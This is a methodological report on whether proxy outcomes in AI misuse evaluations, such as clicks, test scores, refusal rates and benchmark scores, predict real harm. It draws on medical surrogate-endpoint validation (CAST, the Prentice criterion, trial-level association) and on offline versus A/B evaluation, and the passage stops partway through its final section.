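# Choosing outcome metrics that predict real harm in AI misuse evaluations

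## What misuse studies measure and how far it lies from harm

An AI misuse study examines whether AI helps people do harm, or does harm on their instruction. Researchers might send volunteers deceptive emails written by a language model, give novices a chatbot and see how far they get with a laboratory task, or send a model dangerous requests and count the refusals. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and that AI companies tie their own safety commitments to such tests. Readers of a misuse study usually want to know how much money people would lose or how many would be hurt, but the researchers have nearly always measured something else.

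### One email, from sending to loss

Suppose a criminal poses as an IT department and sends 10,000 emails asking recipients to reset their passwords. (The numbers are invented.) Mail servers deliver 8,000 of the emails, and 4,000 recipients open the message. Of these, 400 click the link and 100 type their password into the fake page it opens, which is called credential entry. The criminal gets into only 20 accounts, because some passwords are out of date and some logins require a second code. An attacker's actual use of someone else's account is called account takeover. The criminal moves money out of 5 of the 20 accounts, and banks recover it in 3 cases, leaving two victims with a loss.

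A sequence like this, in which some targets drop out at each step, is called a funnel. The conversion rate is the share of targets at one step who go on to the next. Here it is 25% from click to credential entry and 20% from credential entry to takeover. The click rate is the share of recipients who open the link, and it depends on whether the base is messages sent or messages delivered. The same 400 clicks are 4% of messages sent and 5% of messages delivered.

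The target outcome is the harm that one wants to know about, in this case the two unrecovered losses. A proxy outcome is whatever a study measures in its place, whether or not anyone has tested the substitution. (Medicine has the same problem with what it calls surrogate endpoints, and has methods for testing them.)

Real funnels can be far narrower. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and rewrote some of its links to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. About 350 million emails for an online pharmacy produced 28 "conversions", or one in 12.5 million. They used "conversion rate" for the whole path from email to sale, not for a single step. Counting visits took some care because automated crawlers made 87% of the page requests on the pharmacy site. The copied site took no card details, so the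 researchers counted visits to the purchase page as conversions. These visits were the last step they could observe, and still only a proxy for sales.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers the other end of the chain, with figures drawn from complaints by victims of internet crime. Phishing and spoofing, the categories closest to the email above, accounted for 191,561 complaints and $216 million in reported losses, about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business account to divert payments, accounted for 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion, about $123,000 per complaint. These totals can't be used to compute a conversion rate, because a phishing message that led to a fraudulent transfer may be counted as business email compromise. But they do show that the number of deceptive messages is a poor guide to the money lost.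 Losses also depend on how much money is recovered. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports from the same FBI data that the bureau's recovery team handled about 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million of it.

Suppose an AI system writes the password email and clicks double to 800. If every later conversion rate holds, four people lose money instead of two. But if the additional clickers are merely curious and leave at the login page, the number of passwords entered stays at 100 and the harm does not change. The factor by which AI multiplies total losses is the product of the factors by which it changes each conversion rate and the average loss per victim. A study that stops at the click measures only the first few of these factors, so inferring doubled losses from doubled clicks assumes that the rest multiply to one.

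### Where the usual outcomes fall

Misuse studies differ a good deal in where along this chain they stop.

| Outcome | Place on the chain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, of a model or a person | Before anyone writes a message | Whether anyone would use the knowledge, and whether it would suffice |
| Rating of a message | After writing, before sending | How people react when they meet the message in their own inbox |
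| Stated intention | An imagined click or payment | Whether people do what they predict |
| Click | The recipient opens the link | Everything from the password onward |
| Reply | An alternative to the click, where a conversation begins | Whether the recipient goes on to pay or to disclose anything |
| Credential entry | The recipient types a password | Whether the password works and the attacker uses it |
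| Completed task, such as breaking into a practice network | Whichever stage the task imitates | Whether the same person would succeed against real defences |
| Loss | The end | How much of it would have happened without AI |

The last row is loss. In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints with an AI-related label and $893 million in losses. Those losses are harm, but the figure does not show what AI contributed to them, because some of the criminals would have taken the same money with an ordinary script and a telephone.

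### Uplift, and over what

Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in what a person or attack achieves, compared with a stated baseline. The field has not settled on a definition, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how four organisations use the word. RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) takes uplift studies to be about bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. Anthropic uses the term mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the change from one model version to another, without comparing human performance. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because the name implies an improvement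 and some of these studies find none. In this report, uplift can be zero or negative.

The baseline for measuring uplift also varies. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief, describes companies that compare a new model with a world without AI, with the models of 2023, or with what their competitors already sell. A model could show large uplift on the first comparison and none on the last. Control groups in trials differ too. In some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with 16 practitioners, the control group could use only basic internet search, while in others it could use human experts or rival software.

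Studies can report the effect of AI as a difference or a ratio. Suppose AI raises the click rate of one email from 2% to 6% of messages delivered, and that of another, with a better lure (the pretext of the message), from 30% to 34%. Both differences are 4 percentage points, or 400 additional clicks per 10,000 messages, but the ratios are 3 and 1.13. A rise from 1 to 3 clicks per 10,000 messages is also a ratio of 3, but it adds only two clicks. Anyone who wants to count victims needs the difference, or the ratio together with its baseline.

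Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio U = (performance of human with AI) / (performance of human alone), which they argue allows comparison across tasks because it has no units. That claim seems too strong for scores. If a plan earns 20 points out of 100 without AI and 40 with it, U is 2. If everybody gets another 20 points for legible formatting, U drops to 1.5, though nobody's ability has changed. The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody succeeds unaided, which they treat as a sign that the model has made a new capability possible. In a small trial, this can easily happen by chance. If one person in ten could do the task alone, a control group of eight would still contain no successes 43% of the time.

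### Why researchers seldom measure the harm itself

The most obvious reason misuse studies stop short of measuring harm is that it would be unethical for researchers to help volunteers empty bank accounts or build weapons. Kanich and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching themselves to an attack already under way, under the rule that their involvement should leave no user worse off. That rule is also why they followed users only as far as a purchase page.

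Harm is also rare relative to attempts. At the measured rate, a study with 10,000 emails would produce an average of 0.0008 conversions. Even in the much more favourable invented example above, the difference between two victims and four could easily be due to chance, whereas the difference between 400 clicks and 800 is far too large for that. Early proxies such as clicks are appealing largely because they occur often enough to count.

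Some harm appears late. In the pharmacy campaign, 10% of the clicks came between a week and a month after the email. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, the costliest category in the FBI report at $7.2 billion, takes much longer. Victims see fake profits, put in more money, and discover a problem only when they try to withdraw it. A study that ended after two weeks would find them still satisfied with their investment.

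Good data is also hard to get from attackers and victims. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and so must guess which of their characteristics matter. It adds that employees of AI companies, who are convenient stand-ins, may be more technically sophisticated than many real threat actors. Victims often keep quiet, and the FBI names shame and fear as reasons people do not report sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FBI's $32 million figure for ransomware losses normally leaves out lost business, wages and repair costs, and some organisations report no loss figure at all. Direct access to attack records helps only partly. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), which examined phishing sent from hijacked accounts, estimated how often the attacks succeeded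 but cautioned that its method missed some successes.

### Proxy tasks

Researchers who cannot ask participants to do a harmful task give them a harmless one that resembles it. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks, most of them biological. All nine measured a score, a rating or the completion of an exercise. Where they could compute U, it ranged from 0.94 to 2.5, and each value is a ratio of performance on the harmless substitute task.

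The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about the gap between what their studies measure and real harm. One, running a cybersecurity study, said of the lab environment, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another stressed that a study can feasibly test only one route to harm, so a null result on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

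Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test a proxy task. They describe each task by 18 numbers, covering the thinking it demands, the fields of knowledge, the resources, and features of the risk such as how easily others could detect it, and use these to compute the similarity between any two tasks. Researchers would then check whether results on the proxy predict results on other tasks within a set range of similarity before extending the inference to the dangerous target. They suggest requiring an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other tasks.

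The method is a serious attempt at a problem that most studies ignore, but it is not yet workable. An R² threshold of 0.25 leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. The appendix sets a lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. Its protocol also requires measurements of uplift on the target task, which nobody can obtain for the worst harms, so evaluators have to extrapolate from similar tasks that are safe to test. In the worked example, a protocol for making a harmless protein stands in for a plan to acquire dual-use biological materials. The similarity is 0.78, and the formula gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The parameters are illustrative, as stated in the appendix, but with those values the formula would give a 68% chance even for two tasks with no similarity. The target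 in this example is also a written plan rather than actual harm.

Better statistics do not make a proxy task a closer measure of real harm. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by contrast, concludes after trying out a protocol on volunteers that hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and recommends rich description of how people use the AI. Either way, the data come from the proxy task. *Principles and Guidelines* uses the phrase "a credible answer to the wrong question" for a sound experiment on a badly chosen outcome.

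### Benchmarks

Safety benchmarks lie furthest from harm. They are fixed sets of prompts, and researchers score the model's responses automatically, usually with no human user involved. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks covering misuse and other risks such as bias. Only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard their exact counts as indicative. That share overstates how well the field measures harm, because a benchmark can take its definition from a regulation and still produce a score that doesn't predict injury to anyone.

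Yu and colleagues describe the structure as a proxy of a proxy. A benchmark's designers first reduce an idea such as "safety" to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. In 79% of the benchmarks, that number was mainly or solely a pass/fail rate, which gives a trivial failure the same weight as a grave one. Even with a finer scale, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established what a unit of the score corresponds to.

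They suggest a modest repair, multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their inputs for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show how much this can matter. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones, so it failed to refuse sexual prompts about seven times as often. But sexual requests were also over a hundred times as common in a large sample of real conversations, so the products are roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request and 900 unrefused sexual ones per 100,000 queries. (The published table has a much lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) This estimates exposure better, but it doesn't measure what users did with the answers or whether they could have found the same material elsewhere.

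Whether the proxy is a refusal rate, a click or a stolen password, we need to know when a change in it indicates a change in harm.

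## How medicine tests whether one outcome can stand in for another

Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats that start too early, in the heart's lower chambers. They are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and good reason to hope the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of these drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

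The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%). For the main part of the trial, the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to active drug or placebo.

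After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs did worst on the events they were meant to prevent, non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeat, with 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, summarised the final count, in which 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

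The first count amounts to about 46 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. Every patient in the comparison had already responded to one of the drugs, so a failure to change the surrogate can't explain the result. A study that measured only heart-monitor readings would have reported success in three quarters of patients.

### The Prentice criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, describe as the pioneering step in the field. Under this definition, an outcome is a valid surrogate if a test of whether treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the target. This requires that a treatment with no effect on one outcome also have no effect on the other.

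Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the four conditions that researchers check in practice:

- Treatment changes the target.
- Treatment changes the surrogate.
- The surrogate predicts the target.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, treatment makes no further difference to the target.

The last condition is usually called the Prentice criterion. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the target, it requires f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), meaning that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received does not help predict the target.

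Buyse and Molenberghs applied the conditions to a trial of interferon-alpha for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the target was losing at least three by one year. Interferon made patients worse, with 54% losing three lines by one year, compared with 38% on placebo. The figures for the surrogate were almost identical (54% and 37%). Patients who had lost two lines at six months had 19 times the odds of losing three by one year.

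To check the Prentice criterion, we compare patients who had the same result at six months. Among those who had not lost two lines by then, 9 of 65 on placebo (14%) and 9 of 40 on interferon (22.5%) had lost three by one year. Among those who had lost two, the figures were 30 of 38 (79%) and 38 of 47 (81%). If the criterion holds, the percentages for placebo and interferon should be equal within each group. They differ a little, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34).

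This doesn't show that the criterion holds, because a test with too few patients can miss a real difference. A small trial therefore "passes" more easily than a large one, and the criterion can only rule out poor surrogates. It is also extremely strict, since a surrogate that captures 95% of the effect fails. Requiring a clear effect on the target is somewhat circular too, because researchers who have already measured one no longer need the surrogate.

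Even if the surrogate predicts the target and captures all of the treatment's effect on it, a change in the surrogate may not mean a change in the target. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an artificial data set with 500 patients in each group and a surrogate that can be low, medium or high. In both groups, the target event occurs in 20% of patients with a low value, 50% with a medium value and 80% with a high value. Treatment reduces the number of patients with a medium value from 300 to 100, and increases the numbers with low and high values by 100 each. These two shifts have opposite effects on the number of events and cancel out, so 56% of each group have the event.

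Another problem is that randomisation makes the two treatment groups alike at the start, but trials don't randomise the surrogate. Patients with the same surrogate value on drug and on placebo may therefore differ in other ways. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing such patients is not the same as fixing the surrogate by experiment, so data can satisfy the criterion without a causal link between the two effects.

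### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed replacing the yes-or-no test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

The unadjusted effect is the treatment's effect on the target outcome, and the adjusted effect is what remains of it after the analysis accounts for the surrogate. If nothing remains, the proportion of the effect explained by the surrogate (PE) is 1. One proposed rule is to accept a surrogate only if the lower confidence limit of PE exceeds some value such as 0.5 or 0.75.

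In the eye trial, the unadjusted effect, measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio, was 0.66, and the adjusted effect was 0.36. This gives a PE of 0.45, which is surprisingly low for two outcomes so closely associated. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 4.35, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that a trial with 1,900 patients instead of 190 would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

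The interval is wide because PE divides by the effect on the target, and most trials estimate that effect poorly. Researchers would rarely need a surrogate in a trial large enough to estimate it well.

PE is also not a true proportion, because it can exceed 100%. For normally distributed outcomes in standard units, Buyse and Molenberghs showed that PE equals the correlation between surrogate and target within the treatment groups, divided by the relative effect (the effect on the target divided by the effect on the surrogate). With a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate "explains" 150% of the effect if the relative effect is 0.6, but 50% if it is 1.8. PE therefore combines how closely the outcomes track each other in patients with how much treatment changes each of them.

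Researchers still judge a surrogate by the share of a treatment's effect that passes through it. In *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025) divide a treatment's effect on survival into a part that passes through a repeatedly measured marker and a part that does not. They note that researchers typically regard a share above 0.8 as sufficient, although there is no agreed threshold. Their method can combine several trials, but it assumes that the patient characteristics and random effects in the model capture every common cause of the marker and survival.

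### Association among patients and association among trials

Statisticians now usually check for two kinds of association between a surrogate and a target outcome. An individual-level association means that patients with a better surrogate value also tend to have a better target outcome. A trial-level association means that, across many trials, the effect of treatment on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target. Any group of patients can provide evidence for an individual-level association, but a trial-level association usually requires a meta-analysis of randomised trials, or one large trial that researchers can split into units such as countries (Buyse, 2011, *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*).

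A surrogate used in breast cancer predicts how individual patients fare but is a poor guide to how well a treatment works. When patients receive drugs before surgery, the tissue removed sometimes contains no remaining cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for relapse and other adverse events, meaning they had these events at less than half the rate of other patients. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so knowing how much a treatment raised the rate of complete response was almost no help in predicting how much it reduced relapses.

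One explanation is that patients with milder disease are more likely to have a complete response and less likely to relapse, whichever drug they take. This produces a strong association between complete response and lower relapse risk among patients, even if improving the surrogate doesn't help any of them.

Another explanation, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important, is that doctors see the surrogate and act on it. They may give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response. If that treatment works, patients given a drug with a low response rate may have the same survival as patients given a drug with a high one. This can erase the trial-level association even if the surrogate is on the causal path. The same problem is likely in studies of attacks when defenders respond to the proxy, for example by locking the accounts of people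 who clicked.

Even a perfect correlation among patients does not ensure that a drug that improves the surrogate also improves the target outcome. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) examines the case of perfect correlation within each treatment group. Suppose higher scores are better, and each placebo patient's target score equals their surrogate score, with both averaging 50. On the drug, each patient's target score is exactly 10 points below their surrogate score. If the drug raises the average surrogate score to 55, the average target score is 45, so the drug improves the surrogate by 5 points and worsens the target by 5.

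### Predicting one effect from the other

To study trial-level association, researchers treat each trial as one data point. They plot the effect of treatment on the target (y) against its effect on the surrogate (x), and fit a line:

y = a + bx + error

The slope b is the change in the predicted effect on the target for each additional unit of effect on the surrogate. The intercept a is the predicted effect on the target when a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in target effects that the line accounts for. According to Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, an ideal surrogate has a non-zero slope, a zero intercept and no scatter of trials around the line. A non-zero intercept would suggest that the treatments affect the target in some way that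 the surrogate does not capture.

Suppose that six trials of blood pressure drugs have produced the following results. (The numbers are invented.)

| Trial | Fall in blood pressure (mmHg) | Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 10 |
| E | 10 | 8 |
| F | 12 | 13 |

The best-fitting line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so each additional mmHg goes with one more stroke prevented per 1,000 patients. R² is 0.85.

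A seventh trial now reports a fall in blood pressure, but its investigators have not followed patients for long enough to count strokes. The line supplies a best guess, and a prediction interval shows how far off the guess might be. For a fall of x₀, the interval is

a + bx₀ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of past trials (6) and x̄ is the average fall in those trials (7 mmHg). The sum of squared distances from that average is 70. The typical distance of a trial from the line, s, is 1.73, and the multiplier for 95% confidence with six trials, t, is 2.78. The 1 under the root represents the scatter of the new trial, and the other two terms represent our uncertainty about where the line lies.

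If the new drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg, the interval runs from 2.8 to 13.2 strokes prevented, so we can predict a benefit. If it lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg, the best guess is 4 strokes prevented, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5, so the drug might do nothing or cause strokes.

### The surrogate threshold effect

Setting the lower end of the interval equal to zero and solving for x₀ gives 5.3 mmHg. This is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets us predict a non-zero effect on the target with the stated confidence.

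The threshold depends heavily on the scatter. If each of the six trials lay twice as far from the same line, R² would drop to 0.59 and the threshold would rise to 11.7 mmHg. Only trial F had a fall that large. The slope would still be 1 and blood pressure would still be a reasonable predictor on average, but almost no drug could be shown to work from its effect on blood pressure alone.

I find the threshold more useful than R² for judging a single study, because researchers can compare it directly with their own result.

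 A drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg falls short of it even though R² is 0.85.

The calculation above treats each trial's results as exact. Papanikos and colleagues use a model that treats each trial's two effects as uncertain estimates of the true effects, with errors that may be correlated because both estimates come from the same patients. They test the model's predictions by leaving out one trial at a time, predicting that trial's effect on the target from the other trials, and checking whether the 95% prediction interval contains the effect the trial found.

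The same approach gives the probability that a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the target. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes such measures and extends them to patients with different characteristics. In the invented example, a drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg has about a 6% chance of increasing strokes, and one that lowers it by 2 mmHg has about a 20% chance. The paper points out that the risk depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation, so some risk remains when the effects are small even if the correlation is strong, and large effects can make it negligible even if the correlation is weak.

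### The surrogate paradox

CAST is the standard example of the surrogate paradox. The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, and patients with fewer extra heartbeats were less likely to die, but the drugs increased deaths. Drawing on work by Tyler VanderWeele, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three situations in which this can happen.

The treatment may affect the target without acting through the surrogate. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by suppressing extra beats but causes 56 in some other way. The net result is 46 additional deaths per 1,000, as in CAST, but the heart monitor shows only that the extra beats were suppressed.

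Confounding between the surrogate and the target can also produce the paradox. A badly damaged heart might cause both extra beats and death. Extra beats would then predict death even if suppressing them saved nobody, in which case no benefit would offset any harm from the drug. CAST's results fit this explanation as well as they fit a direct effect, and we cannot tell from the death counts which is right.

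Finally, a treatment may raise the surrogate in some people when the outcome depends on it only in others. Suppose a drug raises a blood marker by 2 points in 70 of 100 patients, whose survival doesn't depend on the marker. In the other 30, each point of the marker adds ten months of life, and the drug lowers it by 1 point. On average, the drug raises the marker by 1.1 points and a higher marker lengthens life, yet the drug shortens life by an average of three months. This happens even though the drug affects survival only through the marker and there is no confounding. The password email from the previous section is a milder example, because AI doubles the clicks by attracting curious people who would never type a password.

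*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents VanderWeele's three situations as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. If the answer to each is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate. The answers rely on judgement rather than a test, but this approach takes little effort and does not require a meta-analysis.

Data from a single trial cannot settle these questions, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. We never see how one person's surrogate and target would each have changed. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of ways in which patients' treated and untreated outcomes might be related, and choose the transformation of the surrogate that performs best under the least favourable one. If the data are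 compatible with effects that run in opposite directions, the method shrinks the transformed surrogate towards zero, which amounts to ignoring it. This caution makes its predictions weaker where the surrogate was in fact sound.

### Three levels of evidence

Health technology assessment agencies advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, and they tend to be more sceptical of surrogates than the regulators who license drugs. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of three levels of evidence that these agencies widely accept.

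Level 3, the weakest level of evidence, is a plausible mechanism that puts the surrogate on the path from the disease to the outcome that matters to patients. Level 2 is an association between the surrogate and that outcome in individual patients, from observational studies or trials. Level 1 is an association, across randomised trials, between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Before CAST, the case for suppressing extra heartbeats rested on a plausible mechanism and an association among patients, so it would have reached level 2.

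There is no international agreement on how strong a trial-level association must be. The German agency IQWiG considers a correlation high if it is at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72). This is far stricter than the R² of 0.25 that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested for AI proxy tasks, although the two figures come from different kinds of analysis. Germany's rules also allow a surrogate threshold effect to support a surrogate that falls below the required correlation.

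Practice is less strict than the framework. Taylor and colleagues cite an analysis of 291 assessment reports from nine agencies. Of these, 61 relied on surrogate endpoints, and they were inconsistent in considering whether those endpoints had been validated. Taylor and colleagues also cite a review of trials in leading medical journals from 2005 and 2006, where 17% used a surrogate as the primary outcome and only a third of those discussed its validity. Reporting checklists for such trials now exist.

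The published estimates of trial-level R² vary enormously:

| Surrogate | Target | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, breast cancer | Survival without relapse or other events | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Buyse and colleagues |
| Disease-free survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Buyse and colleagues |
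| Three-year change in kidney function | Kidney failure or severe loss of function | 66 | 0.97 (0.82–1.00) | Taylor and colleagues |

Complete response does not meet any standard for a stand-in outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration still accepts it for accelerated approval of breast cancer drugs, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous but clinically tenable.

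The clearest success is the kidney measure, the slope of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is the yearly change in how fast the kidneys filter blood. A treatment that slows the decline by a further 0.75 millilitres per minute per year (for a standard body size) is associated with a 23% lower hazard of the target outcome. The intercept is close to zero, so treatments that do not change the slope have little average effect on the target outcome.

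Part of this success comes from how close the surrogate is to the target. Besides dialysis and transplantation, the target includes a GFR below 15 and a doubling of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. When researchers removed the doubling of creatinine from the target, R² fell only to 0.92, but its interval widened to 0.56–0.99. Disease-free survival has a similar advantage, because a death counts as an event in both the surrogate and the target. Using disease-free survival still saves years. In the breast cancer trials, it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

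Small changes in definition matter too. Many treatments shift GFR immediately, before a steadier long-term trend begins. When researchers measured only the long-term trend, R² for the main target was 0.55 instead of 0.97.

### From one class of treatment to another

Buyse and Molenberghs observed that, under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid only for a specific treatment, unless it is practically identical to the target outcome. In support of this, Taylor and colleagues later reported that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths when the treatment is a statin, but appears less predictive for other cholesterol-lowering drugs such as fibrates. For this reason, level 1 evidence has to come from trials of the same class of treatment, in the same disease and with the same kind of comparison.

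A surrogate can also lose its validity as medicine changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers often measure progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Buyse and colleagues report that its trial-level R² with overall survival was 0.98 in 10 trials from a period when patients whose cancer progressed had only fluorouracil-based treatments available. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakens as more treatments become available after progression. Papanikos and colleagues offer a different explanation, though both could be true. They point to the mixture of drug classes, since the earlier work covered only modern chemotherapy and later work added targeted drugs.

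A failure in one group of patients does not automatically carry over to others either. The CAST investigators wrote that they did not know whether their results applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current role, argues that doctors later extended the findings to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

This is a problem for researchers with a new class of treatment, who want a surrogate because they lack data on the target but need data on the target to validate the surrogate. Papanikos and colleagues partly address it with a model that gives each class its own slope and intercept but assumes that these resemble those of other classes, so that a class with few trials can borrow information from the rest. A more flexible version uses the data to determine how much each class's slope borrows, which protects an unusual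 class from being pulled towards the average. But for a class with no trials of its own, the model can only use the average of the others, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether that class is an exception.

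## Testing whether AI evaluation scores predict outcomes in use

Companies that build products on language models face a similar problem whenever they change a product. A new prompt might help users or annoy them, and the reliable way to find out is an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. These tests often take weeks, so companies also score each version offline, on sample tasks with no live users. Another language model, called the "judge", often does the scoring.

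In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when a company can skip the A/B test and use the offline score to decide whether to ship a change. Schultzberg treats each product change as a trial. A company that has tried many similar changes can plot their effects on users against their effects on the score, as medical researchers do with drug trials.

### Four claims about validity

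Schultzberg separates four things people might mean when they call a score valid. (The phishing column is an added illustration.)

| Level | Unit | Typical evidence | Equivalent for phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One model output | The judge agrees with human raters | A judge and an expert give an email the same rating |
| Cross-system | One model | Benchmark scores agree with human preferences | Models with higher scores write emails that experts find more convincing |
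| Unit-level | One user within a trial | Score and outcome for the same user | AI affects a recipient's losses only through the click |
| Trial-level | One change to the product | Effects on score and outcome from many past changes | AI tools that raise clicks more also raise losses more |

Companies usually check output-level or cross-system validity, but the decision to skip an A/B test depends on trial-level validity. Even if a judge agreed with human raters about every answer, its scores could fail to predict whether users come back.

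Unit-level validity is the Prentice criterion from the previous section. Offline scoring offers no natural way to check it, because the score is for a model's answer while the outcome is for a user. Even if a company could check it, the result would not show whether the score has trial-level validity, because Schultzberg proves that the two are independent.

The proof uses two artificial cases. In one, each change raises the score by either 1 or 2 points, and a separate coin toss determines whether it raises or lowers the outcome by 1 point. Within each experiment, a user's outcome is the score multiplied by a fixed slope, plus noise. For example, if a change raises the score by 2 and lowers the outcome by 1, the slope is −0.5. The change affects users only through the score, so the Prentice criterion holds exactly in every experiment. But a company that sees a new change raise the score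 by 2 points has a 50% chance of making the outcome worse, because it doesn't know the slope for that change.

In the other case, every change has the same effect on the score as on the outcome, so trial-level prediction is perfect. But each user's score and outcome also contain separate random noise, which makes the score only a rough guide to what the change did. Knowing which version a user received therefore still helps predict the outcome, so the Prentice criterion fails in every experiment.

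The first case is more worrying for misuse research. A study could establish that AI increases losses in one phishing campaign entirely by increasing clicks, but this would not help predict losses in the next campaign if the value of a click to the criminal varies between campaigns.

### Noise in the effects

To estimate the trial-level association, a company needs past changes that it both scored offline and A/B tested. It can only estimate each change's effects on the offline score and the A/B test outcome, and random error in these estimates makes the association look weaker than it is.

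Schultzberg's running example is an AI support agent. The true effects of changes on its score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so the reliability of the measured effects (the share of their variance that is real) is 4/5 = 0.8. The true effects on how many customers get their problem solved have a variance of 0.09, and error adds another 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe

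0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

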